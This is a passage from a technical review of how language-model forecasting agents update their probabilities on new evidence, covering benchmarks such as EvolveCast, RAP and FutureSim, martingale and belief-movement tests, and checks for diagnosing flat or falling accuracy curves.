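EvolveCast, by Yuan and colleagues, applies this kind of test to real news. Each of its 1,613 pairs contains a yes-or-no question from Metaculus and a news item. The questions date from after October 2023, and each had at least 100 forecasts. Each model forecasts before and after seeing the headline.

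The six models tested had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Three had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to reason before answering, and the other three were ordinary models of the same sizes. None is close to a frontier model, so the results are weak evidence about agents like those in FutureSim.

The direction of a change could be up, down or still. The direction of the models' changes matched the crowd's in 21 to 35% of cases, depending on the model and on whether Yuan and colleagues used its stated confidence or the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. Picking one of the three labels at random would match 33% of the time, whatever the crowd did, and nine of the 12 results were below that. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models "often track the correct update direction", but these figures don't support that.

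These figures may understate how well the models updated, though. A model stated its confidence as a whole number from 1 to 10, so its smallest possible change was about 10 percentage points. For these forecasts, Yuan and colleagues set the minimum size of a change to zero, so any movement in the crowd's forecast counted. If the crowd rose from 62% to 64% and the model stayed at 6, the model was marked wrong.

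Asking the models directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all avoids this problem. The best model matched the crowd 49% of the time. This is better evidence for the claim about direction, but the larger models very often answered "still", meaning no change. If the crowd's forecast didn't move in about half of the cases, a model that always answered "still" would have done just as well. At most, I think the two results together show that small models sometimes recognise which way a headline points but are bad at turning that into a number.

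Yuan and colleagues also conclude that the models respond much too weakly. But their measures of size are squared, so they can't distinguish weak responses from exaggerated ones. The typical gap between a model's change and the crowd's was 15 to 17 points. The models' forecasts were further from the crowd's after the news than before, by 0.021 to 0.025 in squared error. That would happen if the models' forecasts stayed the same while the crowd's moved, or if the models' forecasts moved erratically.

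#### Are the two scales comparable?

The models' numbers and the crowd's are on different scales. Yuan and colleagues convert the crowd's probability $P$ into a confidence score:

$$h = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\log_2(2P)}}$$

The size comparison is distorted when the crowd rises, but roughly right when it falls. A crowd at 50% scores 0.50, but a crowd at 100% scores only 0.73. If the crowd rises from 50% to 90%, its score rises by 0.20, so a model that made the same move would seem to have over-reacted by a factor of two. If the crowd falls from 50% to 10%, its score falls by 0.41, close to the real change of 0.40.

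The conversion doesn't affect direction, because $h$ always rises with $P$. But Yuan and colleagues define $P$ as the crowd's probability for the correct outcome, while the model rates how likely the event is to happen. The definition may just be loosely worded, but taken literally it would reverse the crowd's direction on every question that resolved no, and a model that agreed with the crowd on those questions would count as wrong.

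#### Did the headline move the crowd?

To find news items, Yuan and colleagues treated each new comment on a Metaculus question as a sign that something had happened. They searched for articles from the week before and kept the one most similar in text to the comment. This procedure does not check whether the article changed anyone's forecast.

The crowd's change also appears to cover the whole period since the question opened, whereas the model is given one headline. Suppose the crowd's forecast falls from 70% to 30% over several months and then rises to 35% after a new article. A model that raises its forecast in response to the article would count as wrong.

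Also giving the models all the earlier news items should have reduced this mismatch, but it didn't help. The two larger reasoning models matched the crowd less often, with their rates falling from 35% to 32% and from 34% to 30%. Telling the models the crowd's forecast didn't consistently improve the results either. So the mismatch is probably not the only reason for the poor results.

Work on prediction markets shows how much the choice of article can matter. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (Yu, Zhao et al., 2026) paired daily price changes with an average of 11 to 13 recent articles each. A language model was shown each price change and judged whether any of the articles explained it. It found an explanation for about 10% of the changes on Polymarket and 19% on Kalshi. These shares depend heavily on which model is the judge, since one found an explanation for 12%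 of changes and another for 48%.

Yu and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the next day's price from the articles and earlier prices. It got the direction right 34% of the time on Polymarket and 56% on Kalshi. For changes that an article seemed to explain, those figures rose to 53% and 71%. The higher figures overstate its accuracy, because the judge knew the direction of each change and favoured articles that pointed that way. Still, a test that pairs price changes with irrelevant articles will make even a strong model look bad at judging direction.

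### Exact answers in poker and coin tossing

In poker, the reference can be calculated from known evidence, which avoids the doubt about what moved the crowd. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from 2024, during two-player games. They compared these beliefs with two calculated answers, one based only on the cards and one that also used the opponent's actions.

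The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the answer that ignored the opponent's actions than to the one that accounted for them. It gave weak "trash" hands a 17% probability when the calculated probability was 66%. Its updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was about 0.06.

Ilanyan and Jain call these overly large updates "belief inertia", although the name suggests updates that are too small. They describe a model that changes its belief by about the same amount whatever the evidence. Such a model over-reacts to trivial evidence and may under-react to decisive evidence, and an average update size would not show this.

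A model could reason well and still differ from the calculated answer if it assumed a different strategy for its opponent. The strategy matters because a bet from a frequent bluffer is weak evidence of a good hand. Models may also encode information that their answers don't reflect. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, 2026) trained simple predictors on the internal activations of three open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 70B. In four of five tests, these predictors recovered hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's card, more accurately than the models' answers did.

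In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models either a written-out sequence of 64 coin tosses or just the number of heads and tails, then showed them 16 new tosses. Both forms contain the same evidence about the coin, so the models should have responded to the new tosses identically. From the size of each response, Li and colleagues calculated how many tosses the model had treated the old evidence as being worth. The correct value is 64, but the models' values ranged from 20 to 53 for the sequences and from 9 to 151 for the totals.

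Suppose 32 of the first 64 tosses were heads, followed by 12 of the next 16. The correct probability of heads on the next toss is 45/82, or 55%. A model that treats the old evidence as 9 tosses would say about 65%, and one that treats it as 151 tosses would say about 52%. The largest models, with up to 397 billion parameters, came no closer to the correct answer than the smallest. When models wrote out the counts while reasoning, however, they treated the old evidence as 58 to 67 tosses in either form. Whether a model under-reacts or over-reacts can therefore depend on how the evidence is written down.

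### Frontier models judged by outcomes

Igoe and colleagues tested two much stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on hypotheses from biology, such as whether a drug raises the activity of a gene in a certain type of cancer cell. They revealed up to 16 related experimental results one at a time and asked the models for a new probability after each. The reference was the result of the experiment that tested the hypothesis directly.

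On average, every model raised its estimate after supporting results and lowered it after contrary ones. To judge whether the updates were the right size, Igoe and colleagues compared the weight of each update with how much more often the hypothesis turned out to be true. The slope of this relationship, $\beta$, is 1 if updates are the right size and below 1 if they are too large. If $\beta$ is 0.5, for example, a model that moves from 20% to 43% should have moved only to about 30%.

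Every model had a $\beta$ below 1, ranging from 0.13 for a Qwen3 model not trained on the task to 0.89 for a version that was, with the two frontier models in between. So the models over-reacted, the opposite of what Yuan and colleagues concluded about much smaller models reading headlines. Random variation in a model's answers also lowers $\beta$, because it is unrelated to the truth, so a low value doesn't prove that a model consistently exaggerates the evidence.

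A model can forecast well even if its updates are the wrong size. Another trained version of Qwen3 had the best Brier score in the test but a $\beta$ of only 0.41.

### RAP: noticing a change and forecasting the next one

An agent has to find evidence as well as respond to it. *RAP* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 356,357 dated research papers on AI and related subjects. It divides 54 fields into topics and calculates each topic's share of its field's papers in every half-year. An agent might have to say whether the topic of reconstructing people's shape and movement from images had gained or lost share within the field of 3D human reconstruction.

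The agents had to predict each change before the half-year began (the Forecast version) and recognise it six months later, when the papers were available (the State version). They could make up to 20 searches per question but never saw the shares themselves. The main test has 2,160 questions across five dates, including some that ask which of several topics gained the most.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on whether a share rose or fell, where guessing would score 50%.

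| Model | State, no search | State, search | Forecast, no search | Forecast, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 52.3 | 72.6 | 53.1 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 49.3 | 64.1 | 49.5 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 49.3 | 63.6 | 49.5 | 47.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.5 | 61.5 | 52.4 | 49.1 |

Searching made the agents much better at recognising changes that had happened, but did not improve their predictions of the next ones. GPT-6 Sol had evidently not memorised the answers, because its State accuracy without search was close to chance even though its training data runs to April 2026, after most of the changes.

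The agents revised their forecasts. GPT-6 Sol's answer about whether a share would rise or fall differed between neighbouring dates 33% of the time, compared with 22% between repeated runs on the same date. To test whether the revisions came at the right times, Wu and colleagues reassigned each question's five answers to random dates. For State questions, this raised GPT-6 Sol's Brier score from 0.190 to 0.328, so the timing of its answers was informative. For Forecast questions, the score barely changed, rising from 0.262 to 0.266. Both Forecast scores are worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

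#### Does noticing a change improve the forecast?

Wu and colleagues also had agents assess the recent change first and then forecast the next one from the same search results. In the control, the agents forecast twice instead. Assessing the change first did not help GPT-6 Sol predict whether a share would rise or fall. It was right 51.9% of the time after the assessment and 53.3% of the time in the control, with almost identical Brier scores.

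The changes may simply have been hard to predict. GPT-6 Sol assessed the recent change correctly 66.5% of the time, but predicting that each change it identified would continue would have been right only 43.7% of the time. Predicting a reversal instead would have been right 56.3% of the time, better than any of its actual forecasts. The same rule would have scored 53 to 54% with three other models' assessments. The rule benefits from hindsight, but it should work if a topic's share fluctuates randomly around a steady level, because two-thirds of changes are then followed by a change in the opposite direction.

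About 30% of the changes were also smaller than one percentage point, and a few papers can cause a change of that size. RAP's forecasting results are therefore weak evidence that agents update badly, although the agents seem to have missed that changes tend to reverse.

The State questions provide stronger evidence, because Wu and colleagues could compare each answer with the papers the agent had found. They calculated whether the topic's share had risen or fallen, using only the papers still visible to the agent when it answered. For GPT-6 Sol, this calculation was right 77.0% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the agent's own answers. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 76.2% and 63.6%. Both agents had found evidence that supported more accurate answers than they gave, and the gap was larger for the weaker agent. A news test could use a similar reference by giving a panel of human forecasters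 the articles an agent had opened and comparing their updates with the agent's.

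## Testing for updates that could have been predicted

Comparing updates with a reference requires a crowd forecast or an exact answer. Researchers can often test updates without either by checking the martingale property mentioned earlier. If an agent assigns an event a 30% probability today but expects to assign it 40%, on average, next week, it should already assign it 40%.

### Why the next update should average zero

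Suppose a forecaster gives event E the probability $P(E)$, and tomorrow an article A will either appear or not. Bayes' rule says what the forecast should become in each case. Weighting the two possible forecasts by how likely they are gives

$$P(A)\,P(E \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(E \mid \text{not } A) = P(E \text{ and } A) + P(E \text{ and not } A) = P(E)$$

So today's forecast equals the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is. In the example of the minister who may resign, the article about the cancelled trip appears in 28 of 100 months and raises the forecast from 20% to 43%. Only 8 of the other 72 months end in a resignation, so without the article the forecast should fall to 11%. The weighted average is 0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11% = 20%.

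The rule covers only the average update. The forecaster in this example knows that the forecast will probably fall, but an unlikely large rise balances the likely small fall. A forecast on a question with a deadline can therefore drift down for weeks even if the forecaster is updating correctly. The size of the next update can also be predictable, since forecasts usually move more on election night than the week before.

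### The martingale score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test whether the earlier forecast predicts the update. They fit a straight line through many pairs of forecasts:

$$p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}} = \beta_0 + M\,p_{\text{old}} + \varepsilon$$

The slope $M$, called the martingale score, should be zero. Suppose an agent's forecasts on four questions go from 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% to 14%, 38%, 62% and 86%. The updates are −6, −2, +2 and +6 points, so the update rises by 2 points for each extra 10 points in the old forecast, and $M$ is 0.2.

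A positive score means that high forecasts tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall further. He et al. call this belief entrenchment, a tendency to update towards one's existing view whatever the evidence. A negative score means that forecasts tend to move back towards the middle, as would happen if the agent had over-reacted earlier and was now correcting itself.

The slope misses some predictable updates. An agent that raises every forecast by 5 points has a slope of zero, although anyone could predict its next update. The constant $\beta_0$ would show this, so researchers should report it too.

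### Movement and uncertainty

A second test uses the whole series of forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, show that a rational forecaster who changes their mind a lot must, on average, also become more certain. They measure movement by adding up the squared updates, and uncertainty by $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster,

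$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t (p_{t+1} - p_t)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[p_{\text{first}}(1 - p_{\text{first}}) - p_{\text{last}}(1 - p_{\text{last}})\right]$$

If an agent forecasts 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, its movement is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.14. Its uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.09, a drop of 0.16.

We can't conclude anything about this agent from the difference of −0.02, because movement and uncertainty reduction have to match only on average. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and forecasts whether both will be heads. The forecast starts at 25%, so the uncertainty to be removed is 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0% and the movement is 0.0625. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The movement never equals 0.1875 in a single series, but it averages exactly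 0.1875 over the four equally likely outcomes.

Movement above the fall in uncertainty suggests over-reaction, or forgetting old evidence. Movement below it suggests under-reaction or entrenchment. The algebra for a single update from $p$ to $p'$ shows why:

$$(p' - p)^2 - \left[p(1-p) - p'(1-p')\right] = (2p - 1)(p - p')$$

The right-hand side averages zero if the updates average zero. It is positive when a forecast above 50% falls or one below 50% rises. So this test, like the martingale score, mostly detects whether forecasts move back toward 50%, and the two usually have opposite signs for the same behaviour. On the four questions above, where $M$ was 0.2, movement is smaller than the drop in uncertainty by 0.02 per question. Because the two tests detect mostly the same thing, agreement between them is much weaker confirmation than agreement between independent tests would be.

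The test cannot detect predictable updates that start at exactly 50%. The right-hand side of the formula is zero there whatever happens next, so an agent that always moved from 50% to 75% would pass.

Based on simulations, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the ordinary test of an average only when total movement across all series is at least 3. A question that starts at 50% and runs until the answer is known contributes 0.25 on average, so 12 such questions would be enough. About 34 would be needed if they started at 10%. These are the minimums for the test to be reliable, and detecting a mild bias would take many more.

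A single series of forecasts can show that a forecaster moves too much if the forecasts change a lot. For a question that starts at 50%, a rational forecaster's total movement provably exceeds 2.69 at most 5% of the time. An agent that switched between 40% and 60% every day would exceed that limit in about ten weeks. No single series can show that a forecaster moves too little.

In their 2019 working paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events. Their forecasts moved 20% more than their falling uncertainty justified, and people whose forecasts moved too much on one event tended to do the same on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair nearly passed the test once rapid fluctuations were removed. An agent's result could be compared with these figures.

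For questions with several options, researchers can add up the movement and uncertainty of every option. This would suit Forecast-Dojo but could mislead in FutureSim, where agents name at most five answers. If an agent first names a candidate in February, at 30%, treating the candidate's January probability as zero gives an excess movement of 0.30, even though the agent may have left the candidate off its January list because it was a long shot.

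### Predicting the error from the latest update

A third test asks whether the latest update predicts the error that remains. With $y$ equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the regression is

$$y - p_t = \alpha + \gamma\,(p_t - p_{t-1}) + \varepsilon$$

Suppose an agent raises 100 forecasts from 40% to 50% and lowers another 100 from 40% to 30%. If 60 of the events in the first group happen and 20 in the second, the agent was 10 points too low after raising its forecasts and 10 points too high after lowering them. The slope $\gamma$ is 1, and the agent should have moved twice as far. If 45 and 35 happen instead, the slope is −0.5, and it should have moved half as far. A positive slope therefore means the agent under-reacted, and a negative slope means it over-reacted.

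This test requires outcomes, but it measures the response to news more directly than the other two tests. The slope that Igoe and colleagues calculated for biology hypotheses is a similar measure in log-odds.

The idea comes from economics. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, argued that forecast errors and new revisions should be unrelated to past revisions. He tested forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests. The forecasters apparently took several revisions to make a change they could have made in one. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, later found widespread evidence of this slow updating among professional forecasters and others.

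Whether forecasts appear to over-react or under-react can depend on whether researchers average them first. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) cites a finding that individual economic forecasters typically over-react while their average under-reacts. One reason is that forecasters see different news. Suppose two runs of an agent each find a different article, and each article justifies raising a forecast from 40% to 50%. The average forecast is then 50%, but somebody who had read both articles might be near 60%. Averaging runs reduces random noise, but it can make an agent look slower to update than any of its individual runs.

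*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the test to the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, which forecast the next values in series of numbers. The slope was negative for all six types of series, ranging from −0.456, when each value was independent of the last, to −0.260, when each value was the previous one plus a random change. The model over-reacted most when the latest number was least informative, as people do in the same experiment. Training it on correct forecasts brought the slopes close to zero.

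Other models did better on a similar task. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made largely rational forecasts of the next value, although their longer-term forecasts showed human-like biases. So not all language models over-react to number series. These experiments also did not involve finding or judging news.

### Entrenchment while a model reasons

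He et al. looked for entrenchment within a model's own reasoning. They gave six models forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept research papers. The models either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of themselves. The researchers tested both methods with no special instructions, with advice to think critically, and with an order to argue only for the model's existing view.

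The martingale score was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought setups. The 18 chain-of-thought scores on forecasting questions averaged 0.037, and all were positive, 15 of them significantly. Of the 18 debate scores on forecasting questions, 12 were negative and none was significant.

A score of 0.037 is small. At this score, forecasts of 80% and 20% would move about 2 points further apart at each reasoning step. Over ten steps, the effect could build up and widen the gap from 60 points to about 86. The average includes setups in which the models were told to stick to their view. Without those setups, the average is about 0.025.

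In forecasting, setups with higher martingale scores tended to have worse Brier scores. He et al. found that chain-of-thought setups with a martingale score near zero did slightly better than always answering 50%, while those around 0.04 did worse. They take this as evidence that entrenchment harms accuracy. The link remained after they adjusted for differences between models and prompts, but other weaknesses in a setup's reasoning could still have caused both the higher martingale scores and the less accurate forecasts.

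The scores may also not reflect the models' own beliefs, because the models didn't state a probability at each step. Instead, a judge model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and estimated the probabilities. Its instructions asked for its own view as an independent observer, and it gave a starting probability before reading the first step. The scores may therefore partly measure how the judge's estimates gradually shift as it reads a one-sided argument. Two human readers' estimates correlated with the judge's at 0.88 and 0.72, which is good evidence that the judge read the arguments as people would, but weaker evidence that its estimates matched the models' own beliefs.

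The six models, which include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4, are now old. The least entrenched was DeepSeek R1, the only one trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Today's agents have had much more of that training, so they may be less entrenched than these results suggest. The models also received no outside evidence while they reasoned, so the experiment didn't test how they respond to it.

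#### Drift from repeating the question

A model's beliefs can also change when it simply answers the same question again. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had small open models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers visible. A model's own answers contain no new information about the question, so its average probabilities should have stayed the same. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled.

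On a test of common sense, Llama's settled beliefs were less accurate than its initial answers. It was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% of the time when Kim and colleagues took its most frequent answer from a long series. Starting the series with five answers that the model had given independently reduced the drift and restored accuracy to 78%, but calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.20. Kim and colleagues point out that the martingale property is necessary for rational updating but does not guarantee calibration.

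An agent that rereads its notes every morning is in a somewhat similar position. Applying the martingale score to GPT-5.5's frozen-archive run in FutureSim would show whether the model's forecasts moved further in the direction they already leaned.

### Over-reaction when results arrive

Tests in which models receive outside evidence give the opposite result. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, plan series of experiments. In one task, a model looked for the best combination of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, it chose five combinations and then saw their published results.

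Akke and colleagues had a judge model read the reasoning in each round and estimate how likely the planner thought each option was to be in the best combination. They also inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.76, so the beliefs in the reasoning fairly closely matched the models' choices.

On all six datasets in this analysis, belief movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty and the martingale score was negative, which indicates over-reaction. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. This first move was larger than the fall in uncertainty justified, although a large first move can be reasonable because the first results are often the most informative.

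Overconfident beliefs about chemistry could have produced the same pattern, because the models would have had to abandon them when the results came in. To check the effect of prior knowledge, Akke and colleagues repeated the tasks with the chemistry disguised, so that a model might choose between birds and cars instead of solvents. The models still over-reacted, which makes overconfidence about chemistry a less likely explanation.

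He's and Akke's findings may both be right, since one study tested models that were only thinking and the other tested models that were receiving data. The strength of the evidence could also matter. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people and markets over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence. If news-reading agents do the same, the two errors could cancel out in an average and leave a score near zero. Researchers should therefore calculate separate scores for days with minor stories and days with decisive ones.

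### What can mislead the tests

#### Poor first forecasts

The derivation assumes that the first forecast was right on average. An agent that starts with a wrong view can update on it perfectly by Bayes' rule and still fail the test. Suppose the events it puts at 80% happen 70% of the time, and those it puts at 20% happen 30% of the time. As evidence comes in, the first group's forecasts will fall by 10 points on average and the second group's will rise by 10. The martingale score is −20/60, or −0.33, which looks like over-reaction even though the only mistake was initial overconfidence.

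First forecasts that are too close to 50% have the opposite effect. If events forecast at 60% happen 70% of the time and events forecast at 40% happen 30% of the time, good updating will, on average, move the forecasts to 70% and 30% and produce a score of +1. The agent is correcting its earlier caution, but the score looks like extreme entrenchment.

Timidity could explain some of the positive scores that He and colleagues found, because a forecast made before any reasoning may well be too close to 50%. If so, moving further from 50% should have made the forecasts more accurate, but the setups with the highest scores had the worst accuracy. Leaving out the first update, and separately checking the calibration of the first forecasts, would help show how much timidity contributed.

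#### Random noise

Noise in the stated probabilities makes a rational agent appear to over-react. If an agent that believes 50% happens to say 58% today, it will probably say something lower tomorrow. In the regression, the same error raises the earlier forecast and lowers the update that follows, which pushes the martingale score below zero.

Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ also adds an average of $2\sigma^2$ of excess movement per update, as Augenblick and Rabin show. For $\sigma$ = 5 points, that is 0.005 per update, or 0.10 over 20 updates. On the "Gulf of America" question, $\sigma$ was 20 points. If every forecast were that noisy, three updates would add 0.24, about as much as a rational forecaster moves in total on a question that starts at 50%.

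The error-on-update regression has the same problem. If the forecasts are only noise around a constant, its slope is −0.5. Gao and colleagues found a slope of −0.456 for independent values, which is close to this. Qwen changed its forecasts when it shouldn't have, but the slope alone can't show whether it was following the latest number or varying at random.

Akke and colleagues developed corrections for the first two tests. For the martingale score, they use the forecast from one step further back:

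$$\tilde{M} = \frac{\text{Cov}(p_{t+1} - p_t,\; p_{t-1})}{\text{Cov}(p_t,\; p_{t-1})}$$

The noise in $p_{t-1}$ is unrelated to the noise in the other two forecasts, so it no longer biases the result. They checked this with a simulated rational agent whose beliefs they read with noise. Its score was −0.035 before the correction and 0.002 after it. Their correction for movement reduced an apparent excess of 0.024 to −0.001. The models still over-reacted after the corrections, which makes the finding much more credible. Noise can't explain He's positive scores either, because it would have lowered them.

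The corrections assume that the noise on one date is unrelated to the noise on the next. This assumption fails if an agent copies yesterday's 58% into its notes and starts from there. Running the agent several times on each date is a safer way to measure noise. Forecast-Dojo used four runs, which don't influence one another when the agent has no notebook. Researchers could take the update from one run and the earlier forecast from another, so that the same random error would not enter both.

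Whether to remove the noise depends on the purpose. Removing it is right when measuring how the agent responds to evidence. But Augenblick and Rabin suggest that large random changes in a belief somebody really holds are themselves a failure of rationality. If an agent orders stock when its belief is at 58% and cancels the order when it is at 45%, with no news in between, the noise costs money.

#### Questions chosen in hindsight

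Selecting questions by how they turned out can make rational updates look predictable. Suppose a rational forecaster is at 70%, and news will move the forecast to 90% or 50% with equal probability. Out of 100 such questions, 50 forecasts move up, and 45 of those events happen. The other 50 move down, and 25 of those events don't happen. If a test keeps only the 70 questions on which the forecast moved towards the truth, the average update is +5.7 points. For forecasts that start at 30% and move to 10% or 50%, the average is -5.7 points. Combining the two groups gives the rational forecaster a martingale score of 0.29.

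The bias is probably much smaller in Forecast-Dojo because its trend filter removed few events, but anyone running these tests on its data should include the events the filter removed.

#### Agents that don't update

An agent that never changes its forecasts has a martingale score of zero. Its movement is zero and its uncertainty doesn't fall, so it passes the second test too. It can still pass when the final outcome is added to the series. If it gives each of 100 events a 20% chance and 20 of them happen, the average movement from forecast to outcome is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, which equals its initial uncertainty. The third test can't be calculated because there are no updates.

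Augenblick and Rabin note that a forecaster who ignores some of the evidence can still pass, because their forecasts match those of a rational person who never saw it. The FutureSim agents that advanced the calendar without revising their forecasts would score perfectly on the first two tests. To detect this failure, researchers need to know what the agents could have read and whether reading it would have made their forecasts more accurate.

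## What a flat or falling trajectory means

An agent's accuracy might stay at 20% for three months because it ignored the news, or because it read everything and nothing helped. The accuracy curve would look the same in either case, so researchers need to examine the logs and rerun parts of the test. The table lists the common causes, the sign that points to each, and a check that can confirm it.

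| Curve | Cause | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Nothing to learn | The market does not improve either | Ask again one day before resolution |
| Flat | Answer known or leaked | Accuracy is high from the first day | Ask without tools; read the first day's searches |
| Flat | Agent not looking | Few searches or revisions after the first day | Require a new forecast on a set date |
| Flat | Evidence not found | The agent searches but never opens the key article | Put the article in the prompt |
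| Flat | Evidence found but not used | The agent opens the article and barely moves | Compare with other forecasters who read it |
| Falling | Confidence without evidence | The skill score falls while accuracy holds | Freeze the archive |
| Falling | Self-conditioning | Old guesses reappear in the notes as facts | Correct the notes and rerun the same date |
| Falling | Accumulated noise | Forecasts wander when there is no news | Average several runs |
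| Falling | Changing question set | The average falls, but scores on individual questions don't | Recalculate on the questions present throughout |

Gains and losses can also cancel out. When Wang and colleagues gave eight models search tools, the models' average error fell below that of a 50% guess on 41 questions and rose above it on 11. If the two groups had been the same size, the average could have stayed flat even though search had changed many forecasts. Counting how many questions improved and how many got worse is therefore useful before looking for a cause.

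### Whether there was anything to learn

A flat curve is evidence against an agent only if a better forecaster could have improved over the same period. In Forecast-Dojo, the market's forecasts became much more accurate, so improvement was possible.

FutureSim is harder to judge, because only some of its questions had a market. For 229 of the 330 questions, none of the four best models gave the right answer, although the way Goel and colleagues filtered the questions suggests that the answers were public by April 2026. If the decisive evidence appeared only on the last day, even a model that interpreted the news perfectly could have had a flat accuracy curve until then.

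Where there is no market, researchers can ask the agent again one day before each question resolves. *WorldReasoner* uses this check to confirm that its archive contains enough evidence. Accuracy was 68.8% at the ordinary forecast dates and 74.7% a day before resolution. In FutureSim, GPT-5.5 reached only 31.2% on the same kind of check. Better updating alone would probably not have raised its accuracy much above that, but another forecaster might have made more accurate forecasts from the same articles.

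It is often impossible to tell a surprising outcome from a bad forecast. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) used Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), FutureSearch's set of 1,417 yes-or-no questions from October 2025, each with a frozen collection of web pages. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on 200 difficult questions. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. Some of these forecasts may have been excellent, since an event with a 20% chance should still happen one time in five.

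Expert forecasters then reviewed 130 of the agent's worst forecasts and found significant reasoning errors in only 24. The true number may be higher, because Liptay and colleagues kept only the errors that recurred in a second run. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat every wrong forecast as a failure to learn.

Sometimes the news itself is misleading. Wang and colleagues describe a film whose opening weekend fell short of every published box-office forecast. The agents found those forecasts and repeated the mistake, and more searching would probably have reinforced it.

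An agent that already knows the answers will also have a flat curve, but near the top of the scale. Liptay and colleagues excluded Claude Opus 4.7 because its training data runs to January 2026 and it showed signs of knowing the outcomes. Researchers can easily check for this by asking the questions without tools. In Wang and colleagues' test, the best model without search had a Brier score of 0.202, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%, so the models evidently had not memorised the results. This check would not detect a leak through the archive, so researchers also need to read what the agent found on the first day.

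### Whether the agent looked

The agent's log shows whether it kept working on a question. In early FutureSim runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents that stopped forecasting after the first day would have had flat curves regardless of the news.

In the final runs, the number of actions ranged from about 500 for Qwen3.6 Plus to about 4,000 for GPT-5.5. The models that improved most when all five started from the same forecasts had also taken more actions in the main runs. But Claude Opus 4.6 forecast substantially better than DeepSeek V4 Pro with a similar number of actions. So an agent that takes many actions isn't necessarily forecasting well, though a low count can reveal neglect.

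Wang and colleagues found a closer link with reading. Across their eight models, pages read per question had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the improvement from search. Claude Opus 5.5 read less than one page per question, and search improved its Brier score by 0.021. Search improved the score of Kimi K3, one of the two models that read the most, by 0.053. Opus 5.5 also made the best forecasts without search, so it may have had less to gain, but starting accuracy and improvement were only weakly related across all eight models.

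Researchers should record searches separately from revisions. An agent that checks a question every week may be right to leave its forecast alone, but one that hasn't searched since January is neglecting the question. To test whether neglect was the problem, researchers can require a new forecast on a set date, giving the agent its usual notes and search budget. If the forecast improves, the agent could have improved it earlier by returning to the question.

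### Evidence the agent missed or misused

If the agent kept searching and its forecasts still did not improve, the fault may lie in its research or in its judgement. BTF-2 helps to separate them. Liptay and colleagues first let four models do their own research in the frozen archive. They then gave all four the same research summaries and no search tools, so that only their judgement could differ. These are the average Brier scores, on the scale where always answering 50% scores 0.25:

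| Model | Own research | Same summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus 4.6 was the best of the four when it did its own research, but it fell behind Gemini when both read the same summaries. Its lead therefore seems to have come from finding better evidence. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model that does its own research also spends longer thinking about the question.

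Each model made a single forecast per question, so the experiment doesn't measure updating. Researchers could adapt it by running both versions on two dates. If an agent's forecasts improve from the first date to the second when it reads the shared summaries, but stay flat when it searches for itself, its searching is probably the problem.

One BTF-2 question, on whether Brazil's lower house would pass a circular economy bill by the end of 2025, shows both kinds of failure. The house had repeatedly scheduled the bill without voting on it. But Brazil was about to host COP30, the UN climate summit, which gave the government a strong reason to want the bill passed. The house approved it 12 days before the summit opened.

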